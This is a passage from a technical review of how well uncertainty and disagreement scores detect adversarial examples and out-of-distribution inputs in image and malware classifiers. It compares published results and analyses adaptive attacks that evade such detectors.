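The committee's designers also used attacked images to choose the threshold. They aimed for 95% accuracy on accepted inputs, measured on a mixture of clean images and images altered by weak and strong attacks. The eight ordinary networks got 51.7% of the mixture right, which equals the average of their accuracies on the clean set and the four attacked sets, so attacked images made up about four fifths of the mixture. The committee still rejected OOD inputs more often than attacked ones, although neither its training nor the choice of threshold used any CIFAR-100 photographs or house numbers.

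Jung and Lau do not report how many clean images the committee rejects at 0.1008, a figure that matters for judging the other rates, but their other results give rough limits. The committee rejected 12.4% of clean images at the looser threshold of 0.183, so it must reject at least about that many at 0.1008. At 0.1008 it rejected 35.1% of images with the mildest corruptions, which tended to score slightly higher than clean ones, so the clean rate is probably below 35%.

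Lowering the threshold from 0.183 to 0.1008 raised the rejection rate on the whole mixture from about 44% to 53%. If the rate for clean images alone rose by a similar amount, it would reach about 21%, though this is a rough guess. The 30% rate for targeted attacks would then be only slightly higher than the rate for clean images, while the rates for OOD inputs would be about four times the clean rate.

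### The committee without the specialists

Jung and Lau also tested the eight ordinary networks alone, at the threshold of 0.183. No attacked images were used to train these networks or to set that threshold.

| Input to the committee of eight | Rejected | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.3% | 97.5% |
| Weak untargeted attack | 26.4% | 86.7% |
| Weak targeted attack | 19.8% | 82.7% |
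| Strong untargeted attack | 34.0% | 18.3% |
| Strong targeted attack | 9.2% | 19.4% |

The rule rejected images from the strong targeted attack slightly less often than clean images. The committee was almost always right about the clean images it accepted, but it was wrong about four out of five of the attack images it accepted.

Untargeted attacks became easier to detect as they got stronger, while targeted attacks became harder. A targeted attack pushes every ensemble member towards the same wrong category, so a stronger one can make the members agree again.

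Jung and Lau did not test the eight networks on OOD inputs, so these results show how the rule fails under attack but not how much its rejection rates differ between adversarial and OOD inputs. At the common threshold of 0.1008, with each committee facing an attack on its own members, adding the specialists raised the rejection rate from 52% to 60.5% for untargeted attacks and from 22% to 30% for targeted ones. Part of this gain may come from a general rise in disagreement, since the larger committee also rejects more clean images.

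In Jung and Lau's full system, a rejected image goes to four more specialists, which may accept it. This system accepted 88.5% of the images from the targeted attack and classified 44.0% of those correctly. The attack was weaker in one respect, because it was designed as if each image would stay with the group of networks that handled the original. Jung and Lau did not test the full system on OOD inputs. The additional specialists might also accept images of house numbers that the first sixteen networks would have rejected.

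### Attacks made on other models

An attacker without access to a system can make adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they transfer. A system can reject far more of these transferred attacks than direct ones. Jung and Lau first tested the committee of sixteen on strong targeted attacks made against only its eight ordinary members, and it rejected 65.4% of them at a threshold of 0.183. When the attack used the gradients of all sixteen members, the committee rejected only about 30%, even at a stricter threshold. Much of the specialists' apparent benefit therefore came from leaving them out of the attack.

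In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018) ran an early test of both kinds of input, using a transferred attack. They compared an ordinary ensemble of five networks with a single network that had five outputs, each trained to predict a different word embedding of the correct label. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. The OOD score was the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the five predicted lists. This sum tended to be small for unfamiliar inputs.

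With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the embedding network rejected 95.9% of house-number images and 54.8% of CIFAR-100 photographs. The ensemble rejected 94.0% and 43.9%, respectively.

For the adversarial test, Shalev and colleagues used larger networks trained on 645 ImageNet categories. They made the adversarial examples with FGSM on a separate network, using a budget of 0.007 (slightly under 2/255). At the same 5% false rejection rate, both systems rejected about 43% of the attacked images. That is far below the rate for house numbers and about the same as the ensemble's rate for CIFAR-100.

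Another rule rejected an image unless all five predictions named the same category. Under this rule, the ensemble rejected 43.9% of attacked images and 11.7% of ordinary ones, while the embedding network rejected 62.0% and 15.2%. With the false rejection rate held at 3% for both, the ensemble rejected 15.4% of attacked images and the embedding network rejected 28.6%. Predictors trained on different targets therefore disagreed more often under this attack than predictors trained on the same targets.

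Shalev and colleagues do not report how many of the attacked images received a wrong answer. Because the two tests used different networks and categories, their results only weakly support a comparison between OOD inputs and attacks.

A transferred attack can also defeat a rejection rule completely. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, studied classifiers that label Android apps as malicious or harmless. They built 24 detectors by combining four network designs with six ways of producing probabilities, including ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference. They based every rejection rule on entropy.

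The unfamiliar inputs here were apps from another source or a later year. Such apps still have a correct label, so they are more like the blurred dog than the house number. Detectors trained on one collection of apps were 98% to 99% accurate on held-out apps from that collection, but only 53% to 83% accurate on a second collection. Rejecting apps with high entropy improved the accuracy of several ensembles on the remaining apps, but made little difference for the plain networks, which gave many apps an entropy of zero. Most detectors also gave low entropy to most apps from later years. Li and colleagues concluded that uncertainty helps somewhat with unfamiliar apps.

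They then altered 1,100 malicious apps so that each kept its function but a stand-in network no longer classified it as malicious. The stand-in was a slightly smaller version of one of the four designs. Under the stronger of two attacks, the twelve detectors based on either that design or one other all had zero accuracy.

Li and colleagues give no rejection rates for these apps, but the rates can largely be inferred from their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. It was 1.000 for ten of the twelve detectors, and 0.985 and 0.996 for the other two. Since every app was malicious, a score of 1 means the detector gave each one essentially zero probability of being malicious. The entropy of such a prediction is also essentially zero, so no usable threshold would have rejected the apps.

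The other twelve detectors remained more accurate. Six of them use the sequence of low-level instructions in an app, which the stand-in network did not use, and were still 84% to 94% accurate. The other six use sequences of calls to system functions and were 66% to 81% accurate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference in features.

Transferred attacks had far less effect on the image committee, which still classified 87% of the images correctly. This is possibly because a malware author only has to keep the program working, while someone attacking an image classifier can change each image only slightly. Transfer alone therefore does not determine how well a rejection rule performs.

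### Confidence and hidden values

The results so far concern scores computed from predictions. Kalita and Singh compared such scores with others that use a network's hidden values, testing all of them on the same fourteen CIFAR-10 networks. One of their scores measures whether a prediction survives small, harmless changes. The system makes six altered copies of an image by rotating it two degrees, making it slightly brighter, raising the contrast, adding faint noise, blurring it and compressing it. The consistency score is

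$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D)$$

where S is the share of copies that keep the original label and D is the average change in the top softmax probability. A low score marks an image as suspicious. Another score, which Kalita and Singh call embedding drift, measures how far the values in the last hidden layer move under the same six changes. They also included a Mahalanobis score like the one that Lee and colleagues proposed, computed from the last hidden layer alone.

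The table gives the AUROC of each score for separating clean images from images altered by non-adaptive PGD and from OOD images.

| Score | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
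| Consistency, noise only | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Embedding drift | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The top softmax probability worked well on OOD images but got worse on adversarial examples as the attack grew stronger. The energy score, another common OOD score computed from the network's raw outputs, gave almost the same results in all five tests.

A score's success on OOD images was also a poor predictor of its success on attacks. Consistency under faint noise was the best of these five scores at detecting house numbers, but it failed almost completely against the strongest attack. Embedding drift was the best score against every attack, although it was the worst on house numbers. Mahalanobis distance and the full consistency score did reasonably well on both OOD images and attacks, with an AUROC of at least 0.72 in every test. One score can therefore separate both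 kinds of input from ordinary images when the attack isn't designed to evade it, but neither of these two scores uses only the uncertainty of a single prediction.

Before running these tests, Kalita and Singh wrote down their predictions that consistency would beat softmax confidence on attacked images but not on CIFAR-100, and that it would lose to energy and Mahalanobis distance on house numbers. These predictions were right for the full score, but Kalita and Singh did not foresee the success of the noise-only version on house numbers.

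They also explain why consistency adds information under attack but little on clean images. Let γ be the lead of the top category's raw output over the next highest, and let Δ be the change in the raw outputs when the image is, say, blurred. The label can switch from category y to category j only if j overtakes y, which requires

$$\gamma \;\le\; \Delta_j - \Delta_y \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

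A switch therefore depends on the original lead and the size of the change. Confidence already reflects the lead. On clean images with similar leads, the size of the change barely separated right from wrong predictions (AUROC 0.515), so testing for switches added little to confidence. An attack makes the wrong category's lead misleadingly large. Blurring or compressing the image partly undoes the attack, and the resulting change shows that the prediction is weaker than its original lead suggested.

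*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested non-adaptive attacks on a broader set of sixteen OOD detectors that work on an already trained classifier, and found a similar pattern. For an ImageNet classifier attacked by PGD with a budget of 4/255, twelve of the sixteen had an AUROC of about 0.05 or less. Only the Mahalanobis detector and a later variant of it performed well, with AUROCs of more than 0.99 and 0.95.

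Lorenz and colleagues note that these detectors perform very well on standard OOD benchmarks, though they did not test ordinary OOD inputs themselves. They conclude that detectors do well on natural or adversarial inputs but rarely on both. Kalita and Singh's results support this conclusion for softmax confidence and energy, which they tested on both kinds of input with the same networks.

### How far the attack pushes the image

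Strong PGD is hard to detect with confidence scores, partly because it keeps raising the probability of the wrong category after the label has changed. Lorenz and colleagues also used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two categories. The table gives the AUROC of five of their detectors against both attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
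|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Energy | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Variant of Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The higher AUROCs for the softmax probability likely arise because DeepFool leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where the network's confidence is low. They do not come from failed attacks, since DeepFool changed the label of every image it attacked. Feinman and colleagues had seen the same effect when they compared an attack that stopped at the first error with one that continued.

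On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector was almost perfect against PGD but no better than guessing against DeepFool. DeepFool changes the input only slightly, which leaves the hidden values close to normal, while PGD pushes it far towards the wrong category, which makes them unusual. Mahalanobis distance and confidence therefore tend to fail on different attacks. A system that used both might catch more adversarial examples, although even the best of these five detectors reached only 0.65 against DeepFool on ImageNet.

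The results also depend on details other than the budget. Lorenz and colleagues and Kalita and Singh all attacked CIFAR-10 networks using PGD with a budget of 8/255, but with different networks and implementations. The AUROC of the top softmax probability was 0.44 in one case and 0.02 in the other. Both figures are below 0.5, so confidence was misleading in both experiments, but how misleading it is can't be reliably estimated from a single test.

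### An attack aimed at consistency

Kalita and Singh then ran an adaptive attack on four of the networks, designed to raise the loss for the true category while keeping the new prediction stable under the six harmless changes. A weight λ set how much stability counted, and λ = 0 gave ordinary PGD.

| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
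| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With λ = 5, the consistency score ranked attacked images as more stable than clean ones, but more than 90% of the attacks had failed to change the prediction, so accepting most of these images would not have been a mistake. The results for λ = 1 are more troubling because, at a budget of 8/255, 86% of the attacks still changed the prediction and the AUROC had fallen from 0.76 to 0.67.

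When Kalita and Singh looked only at attacked images, consistency still separated correct predictions from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87 at every setting. They suggest that this attacker can rarely fool the network while keeping its prediction stable. They tried only one form of adaptive attack, with 20 steps, and do not claim that the score would withstand a stronger one.

### The results side by side

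The table shows the main results. Percentages for Jung and Lau and for Shalev and colleagues are rejection rates, and decimals are AUROCs. Only the attack on the malware detectors and the attack by Shalev and colleagues were transferred from another model.

| System | Score | Threshold | OOD or unfamiliar inputs | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and Lau, sixteen networks | Disagreement | 0.1008; clean rejection rate not reported | CIFAR-100: 86.3%; house numbers: 90.3% | Untargeted: 60.5%; targeted: 30% |
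| Jung and Lau, eight networks | Disagreement | 0.183; rejects 10.3% of clean images | Not tested | Untargeted: 34.0%; targeted: 9.2% |
| Kalita and Singh, fourteen networks | Top softmax probability | None | CIFAR-100: 0.85; house numbers: 0.89 | PGD: 0.37 falling to 0.02 as the budget grows |
| Kalita and Singh, fourteen networks | Mahalanobis distance | None | CIFAR-100: 0.80; house numbers: 0.89 | PGD: 0.72 rising to 0.88 |
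| Kalita and Singh, fourteen networks | Embedding drift | None | CIFAR-100: 0.81; house numbers: 0.77 | PGD: 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Lorenz and colleagues, ImageNet classifier | Top softmax probability | None | Not tested | PGD: 0.04; DeepFool: 0.61 |
| Lorenz and colleagues, ImageNet classifier | Mahalanobis distance | None | Not tested | PGD: 1.00; DeepFool: 0.49 |
| Li and colleagues, 24 malware detectors | Entropy | Several | Rejection raised accuracy for some detectors | Twelve detectors wrong on every app, with almost no uncertainty |
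| Shalev and colleagues, embedding networks | Length of outputs | Rejects 5% of ordinary images | CIFAR-100: 54.8%; house numbers: 95.9% | FGSM: 43%, on a different network and dataset |

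## Why can an ensemble agree on an adversarial example?

Disagreement can reveal an error only if some members of the ensemble don't make it. Jung and Lau's committee of eight ordinary networks rejected images from a strong targeted attack slightly less often than it rejected clean images, so most of those attacks must have shifted the predictions of nearly all the members in the same direction. This is partly due to the arithmetic of probabilities and partly to how separately trained networks respond to the same perturbation.

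### How confidence limits disagreement

Probabilities add up to 1, so one category's probability can rise only if others fall. An attack that makes a wrong category dominant therefore lowers the predictive entropy, even if the attacker never computes an uncertainty score. Smith and Gal describe this as a side effect of ordinary attacks. The disagreement score cannot exceed the entropy, so it must become small too.

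A proof by Jung and Lau contains the exact limit. Suppose there are t categories and the averaged prediction gives the top one a probability of 1 − q. Entropy is greatest when the other categories share the remaining q equally, so

$$J \;\le\; H(\bar p) \;\le\; -q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)+q\ln(t-1)$$

With ten categories and a top probability of 0.99, the three terms are 0.046, 0.010 and 0.022, so disagreement is at most 0.078 nats, or 0.034 on Jung and Lau's base-10 scale. Their committee of sixteen rejected only inputs that scored above 0.1008 on that scale. The maximum possible disagreement is 0.1008 when the top probability is about 0.965, so the rule accepts any image whose average prediction is more confident than that, whatever the individual members predict.

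The same arithmetic shows how many members an attack must fool. If fifteen of sixteen members give the wrong category a probability of 1 and the other member gives the right category a probability of 1, the score is 0.102, just enough for rejection. If that last member instead gives the right category 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, the score drops to 0.085 and the rule accepts the image. In the ensemble of eight, whose threshold was 0.183, one member that disagrees with complete certainty produces a score of only 0.164, so a single disagreeing member is never enough for rejection.

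Targeted attacks push ensemble members towards agreement more than untargeted ones do. The loss in an untargeted attack doesn't depend on which wrong categories gain. If four of eight members become certain that a dog is a cat and the other four that it is a deer, the attack has succeeded completely, but the disagreement score is 0.30 and the rule rejects the image. In a targeted attack, the average probability of the chosen category can reach 0.99 only if each of the eight members gives it a probability of at least 0.92. This fits the results for the committee of eight, which rejected far fewer images from the strong targeted attack than from the untargeted one.

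A confident average also hides differences between members. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, analysed ensembles that choose between two categories. Let p̄ be the probability of one category at the members' average raw output, and let σ² be the variance of their raw outputs. When that variance is small,

$$J \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,\sigma^2$$

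The factor p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.25 when p̄ is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p̄ is 0.99. The same spread of raw outputs therefore produces about 25 times less disagreement when the prediction is confident.

### Why one perturbation can fool many networks

An adversarial example made to fool one network often also fools other networks, even those with different designs or training images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that this happens because networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data.

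In their framework, a feature f is any function that turns an image into a number. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and it is robust if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The shape of a dog's ears may be a robust feature, while a faint texture common in dog photographs may be useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. If two networks rely on the same texture, a perturbation that reverses it can fool both.

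To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target category for each CIFAR-10 training image. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary network put it in the target category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers then trained new networks only on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

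With random targets, the new networks classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the target depended on the original category, so that all dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes would misclassify real dogs, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs.

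Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This supports the link between shared features and transfer, though a comparison of five designs can't rule out other causes.

Fragile features may explain why adversarial examples transfer without explaining every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features. Those examples did not transfer, and networks could not learn a good classifier from them. Gabriel Goh also found that, with random targets, a small part of the accuracy can come from robust features that leak into the altered images. The stricter version avoids this problem because its robust features point to the wrong answer.

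Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the features adversarial examples exploit are of little use to methods that learn from images without labels, such as reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. They concluded that these features are closer to shortcuts specific to one way of training. Such a shortcut is still enough to give an ensemble's members a common weakness if they all learn from the same labelled images.

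Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a rival explanation. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. Activating one feature then also activates others a little. If a target feature overlaps with feature i by εᵢ and the attacker activates feature i by δᵢ, the target's activation changes by

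$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Each term may be negligible, but an attacker can choose the δᵢ so that they all add up. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not vary superposition directly in a real image classifier, so how much it contributes to vulnerability there is unknown. The two explanations are compatible, since the overlapping features may themselves be useful for classification.

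### An attacker who knows all the members

Adversarial examples transfer between models less than the shared-features account might suggest. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that plain PGD examples transferred only weakly between ordinarily trained classifiers, whose sensitivities to attack were almost unrelated. Adversarially trained classifiers, even those with different designs, had more similar sensitivities, and examples transferred better between them.

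Whether an attack transfers between deepfake detectors also depends on what the detectors have in common. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that one attack transferred best between detectors with the same underlying network, while the transfer of another depended more on shared pretraining and training data. Members of an ensemble usually share training data and often a design.

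An attacker with access to every member doesn't need transfer, though. Suppose that each member is sensitive to one direction of change, and that these directions are at right angles, so that a change aimed at one member has no effect on the others. The attacker can add up a small step for each member. Under the ℓ2 norm, the squares of the steps add up, so with K members each step can have length

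$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{K}}$$

If the members of an ensemble are sensitive to orthogonal directions, a perturbation with a budget of 0.7 can move the input about 0.25 along each of eight directions, or 0.175 along each of sixteen. If all members are sensitive to the same direction, it can move the input the full 0.7 along that direction. Shared features therefore reduce the perturbation an attack needs, but a single perturbation can still fool members that share none. This calculation treats the networks as linear, which is only accurate for small changes.

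### Why unfamiliar images tend to split the members

The ensemble's members are all trained to give the same answers on the training images, but not on a house number, so members with different starting weights or designs may extrapolate differently there. Nobody chose the house number to make their answers coincide, whereas an attacker searches the allowed changes for one that moves the averaged prediction.

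The members of an ensemble do not always differ. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement is measured without comparing an input to the training inputs. If the members converge on highly correlated solutions, the uncertainty estimate is narrow even when their shared prediction is wrong.

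Jung and Lau's committee of sixteen networks still accepted 10% to 14% of OOD images. If the networks had each guessed confidently and independently among the ten categories, their disagreement would almost never have fallen below the threshold, so they must extrapolate in partly similar ways. They may all have been unsure in the same way on some of these images. Smith and Gal's map of an MNIST network had large regions, far from any training digit, where entropy was high but disagreement was low, and a rule based on disagreement alone accepts images from such regions.

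Networks can also become very confident far from the data because of how they are built. Many use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. If someone multiplies all the pixel values of an image by a growing number α, the input eventually stays in one region, where the raw output for category k is

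$$z_k(\alpha) = a_k\,\alpha + b_k$$

As α grows, the score of the category with the largest slope aₖ exceeds the others by a growing margin, and softmax turns that margin into a probability close to 1. With two categories, equal b's and slopes that differ by 0.5, the top probability is 73% at α = 2 and 99.3% at α = 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, ReLU networks become overconfident in this way in almost every direction.

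Softmax confidence therefore fails as a score for a single network, but an ensemble has some protection. If the steepest category differs between members, they confidently predict different categories and the disagreement score is high. Disagreement falls towards zero if all members share the same steepest category. The theorem has limited relevance to photographs because their pixel values have a fixed maximum, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data.

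Smith and Gal's network gave a confident answer to a meaningless shape, but they found that shape by searching for one that would cause this error. The example is therefore little evidence of how often unfamiliar images from an ordinary source would do the same.

### Why weak attacks are easier to catch

How far an attack moves an ensemble's outputs towards the wrong category depends on its strength. Suppose five members choose between two categories. Before the attack, their raw outputs favour the right category by 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The attack shifts all five towards the wrong category by the same amount.

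| Shift | Members that favour the wrong category | Average probability of the wrong category | Entropy (nats) | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 2, and one is undecided | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 4, and one is undecided | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.985 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 13 | 5 | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.0005 |

At a shift of 5, the members disagree and both scores rise sharply. At 10, every member is wrong and both scores are back at their original values. At 13, the attacked image has lower scores than the original, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects the original.

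Real attacks don't shift all members equally. With two categories, a change in a member's raw output has the greatest effect on its probability p when p is near 1/2, because the effect is proportional to p(1 − p). An attack that follows the gradient of the averaged prediction therefore gives most weight to members with p near 1/2. A short attack may change the predictions of these members but not those of the more confident ones, so the members disagree. Further steps can then change the remaining predictions.

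Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, observed this rise and fall in a single network with dropout. They attacked one image with BIM at increasing budgets. Uncertainty was near its peak at the budget where the predicted label changed, then fell as the network became confident in the wrong answer.

They then measured detection on whole test sets. The table gives the AUROC for the variance of the predicted probabilities over 50 dropout passes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the perturbation budgets are fractions of the full range. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, they converted the budget to an ℓ2 length.

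| Attack | MNIST, 0.12 | MNIST, 0.30 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 | CIFAR-10, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| BIM | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| PGD | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

On MNIST, a larger budget made the two many-step attacks much harder to detect. It made little difference for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which tend to leave the image near the decision boundary, or for one-step FGSM. FGSM follows a gradient that is accurate only near the original image and never recomputes it, so it may not push the prediction far past the boundary even with a large budget.

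On CIFAR-10, by contrast, detection of BIM and PGD improved as the budget grew. This may be because Tuna and colleagues trained their detector on labelled ordinary and attacked images. Such a detector can learn to treat unusually low uncertainty as a sign of an attack, so a high AUROC here doesn't prove that the attacks raised uncertainty.

One-step and multi-step attacks also have different effects inside the network. Gorton and Lewis used an auxiliary network to count the active features in the last stage of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. On average, clean images activated 126 features, one-step FGSM images 128 and multi-step PGD images 351. This is consistent with the success of scores based on hidden values against strong PGD attacks.

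In Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment, FGSM was instead the hardest attack to detect. They suspected this was because of its low success rate, but the errors in the experiment's code make the result weak evidence.

### Do more varied members help?

If similar responses are the problem, an ensemble could include members that respond differently. Members of an ordinary ensemble could differ more than they do. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) compared ordinary ImageNet ensembles with sets of models found by searching for disagreement on each image. It estimated which pixels influenced each model's answer and found that the ordinary members relied on more similar parts of the image than the models from the search did.

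Adding more members of the same kind may achieve little. Bernardino and Aparicio simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members in which each raw output contained an error common to all members and an error of its own. Averaging M members leaves a variance of

$$s^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{M}$$

where s² is the variance of the common error and τ² that of the individual errors. More members shrink only the second term. With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, the variance is 0.28 for three members and still 0.25 for fifty, so nearly all of what remains is common to every member.

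They then sent the 10% of cases with the highest scores to a simulated reviewer. In all 40 settings, disagreement found fewer of the ensemble's errors than entropy did, by 13 to 65 percentage points. In the settings where individual errors varied most, the gap grew from 13 points with three members to 57 with fifty. The simulations contained no attacks, and entropy did well because most errors were near the boundary, an advantage that a strong attack removes. But the simulations show that disagreement is poor at finding errors that all the members make together, and a successful attack on an ensemble produces such errors.

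Besides the committees of eight and sixteen, Jung and Lau tested a more varied committee of twenty, which included four networks trained on inputs the sixteen had rejected. The table shows the results when they attacked each committee's own averaged prediction with the strong attacks and used the threshold of 0.1008. The shares of wrong answers rejected are calculated from their average coverage and accuracy figures.

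| Committee | Wrong answers rejected, untargeted attack | Wrong answers rejected, targeted attack | Accuracy if it always answered (untargeted / targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary networks | 58% | 27% | 13% / 18% |
| Sixteen, with eight specialists | 70% | 37% | 16% / 18% |
| Twenty, with twelve specialists | 89% | 52% | 24% / 29% |

Under the targeted attack, the largest committee rejected almost twice the share of wrong answers that the smallest did, but it still accepted nearly half of them. Part of the improvement may again come from rejecting more images of every kind. Jung and Lau caution that committee size and specialization changed together, so the gain cannot be attributed to diversity alone.

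Adversarially trained members may share a weakness of their own. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that such networks rely on similar, recognizable parts of objects, and that attacks made on one transfer well to the others and also work against a wide range of other models. *RobustBlack* (2024), however, found that attacks made on very robust networks transfer poorly to ordinary ones. If that holds, a mixture of ordinary and very robust members would be harder to fool with an attack made on only one kind. This fits Jung and Lau's results, in which attacks made on the ordinary members alone were much easier to detect than attacks made on the full committee.

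Apparent gains from combining networks can also disappear under a better attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) studied systems that pick one of their networks at random for each prediction. On three ImageNet photographs shown in the paper, standard Auto-PGD fooled neither of two networks, but ARC, an attack designed for such ensembles, fooled both with the same budget of 4/255. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

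## What happens when the attacker targets the uncertainty score?

An adaptive attack has two goals: a wrong label and an uncertainty score below the threshold. For a classifier f, a score s and a true label y, it looks for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; s(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)\neq y,\;\; \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

and it succeeds if the result is no higher than the threshold τ. Attackers often fold both goals into one quantity, the classifier's loss minus λ times the score, and follow its gradient as in PGD. The weight λ sets how much the score counts.

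The attacker's goals of changing the prediction and keeping uncertainty low conflict at first, because uncertainty usually rises until the image reaches the boundary between categories and falls only beyond it. An attack that gives the uncertainty score too much weight from the start may therefore never cross the boundary. Something similar may explain why Kalita and Singh's attack on consistency, at its highest weight, left more than 90% of predictions unchanged. An attacker can avoid the problem by crossing the boundary first and lowering the score afterwards.

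Two other attacks on the score don't require a change of label.

| Attack | Starting image | Label the attacker needs | Score the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive adversarial example | Dog | Any wrong one | Low |
| Perturbed OOD input | House number | Any of the ten | Low |
| Forced rejection | Dog | None in particular | High |

### Early adaptive attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors, including the dropout detector that Feinman and colleagues had proposed the same year. This detector runs an image through the network several times with different units switched off, and rejects the image if the predicted probabilities vary too much. With 30 passes, it caught 96% of FGSM and saliency-map attacks on MNIST at a false rejection rate below 1%. When Carlini and Wagner used their own attack without adapting it to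 this defense, the detector caught 75% of the altered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

That attack searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label by minimising

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

The term ℓ falls as the target category's raw output overtakes the others, and the constant c balances this goal against the size of the change. To make the attack adaptive, Carlini and Wagner first treated "rejected" as an eleventh category with the raw output

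$$\big(1+U(x)-\tau\big)\cdot \max_i Z_i(x)$$

where U is the dropout variance and the Zᵢ are the ordinary raw outputs. This output is the largest whenever U exceeds the threshold, so an image that the combined system labels "truck" has both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

The detector still caught 60% of the images, which Carlini and Wagner attributed to how the attack was set up. U depends on probabilities that can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single value of the weight c kept the two goals in balance. After they changed the objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Dropout variance can't detect a change that fools the network in the same way whichever units are dropped.

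Feinman and colleagues also used a density estimate, which was harder to evade on MNIST. Evading it raised the average ℓ2 length of the change from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the density estimate failed even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner compared each photograph with its closest adversarial example, and in 80% of cases the adversarial example had the higher density. Feinman and colleagues found that density fell for 92.4% of images under the same type of attack. The two groups used different networks, and Carlini and Wagner's was more accurate, but the disagreement weakens the premise that adversarial examples reliably move into low-density regions.

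Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they tested by designing attacks for them. They also warned that testing a defence with the most obvious attack objective often makes it look much stronger than it is, as it did for dropout.

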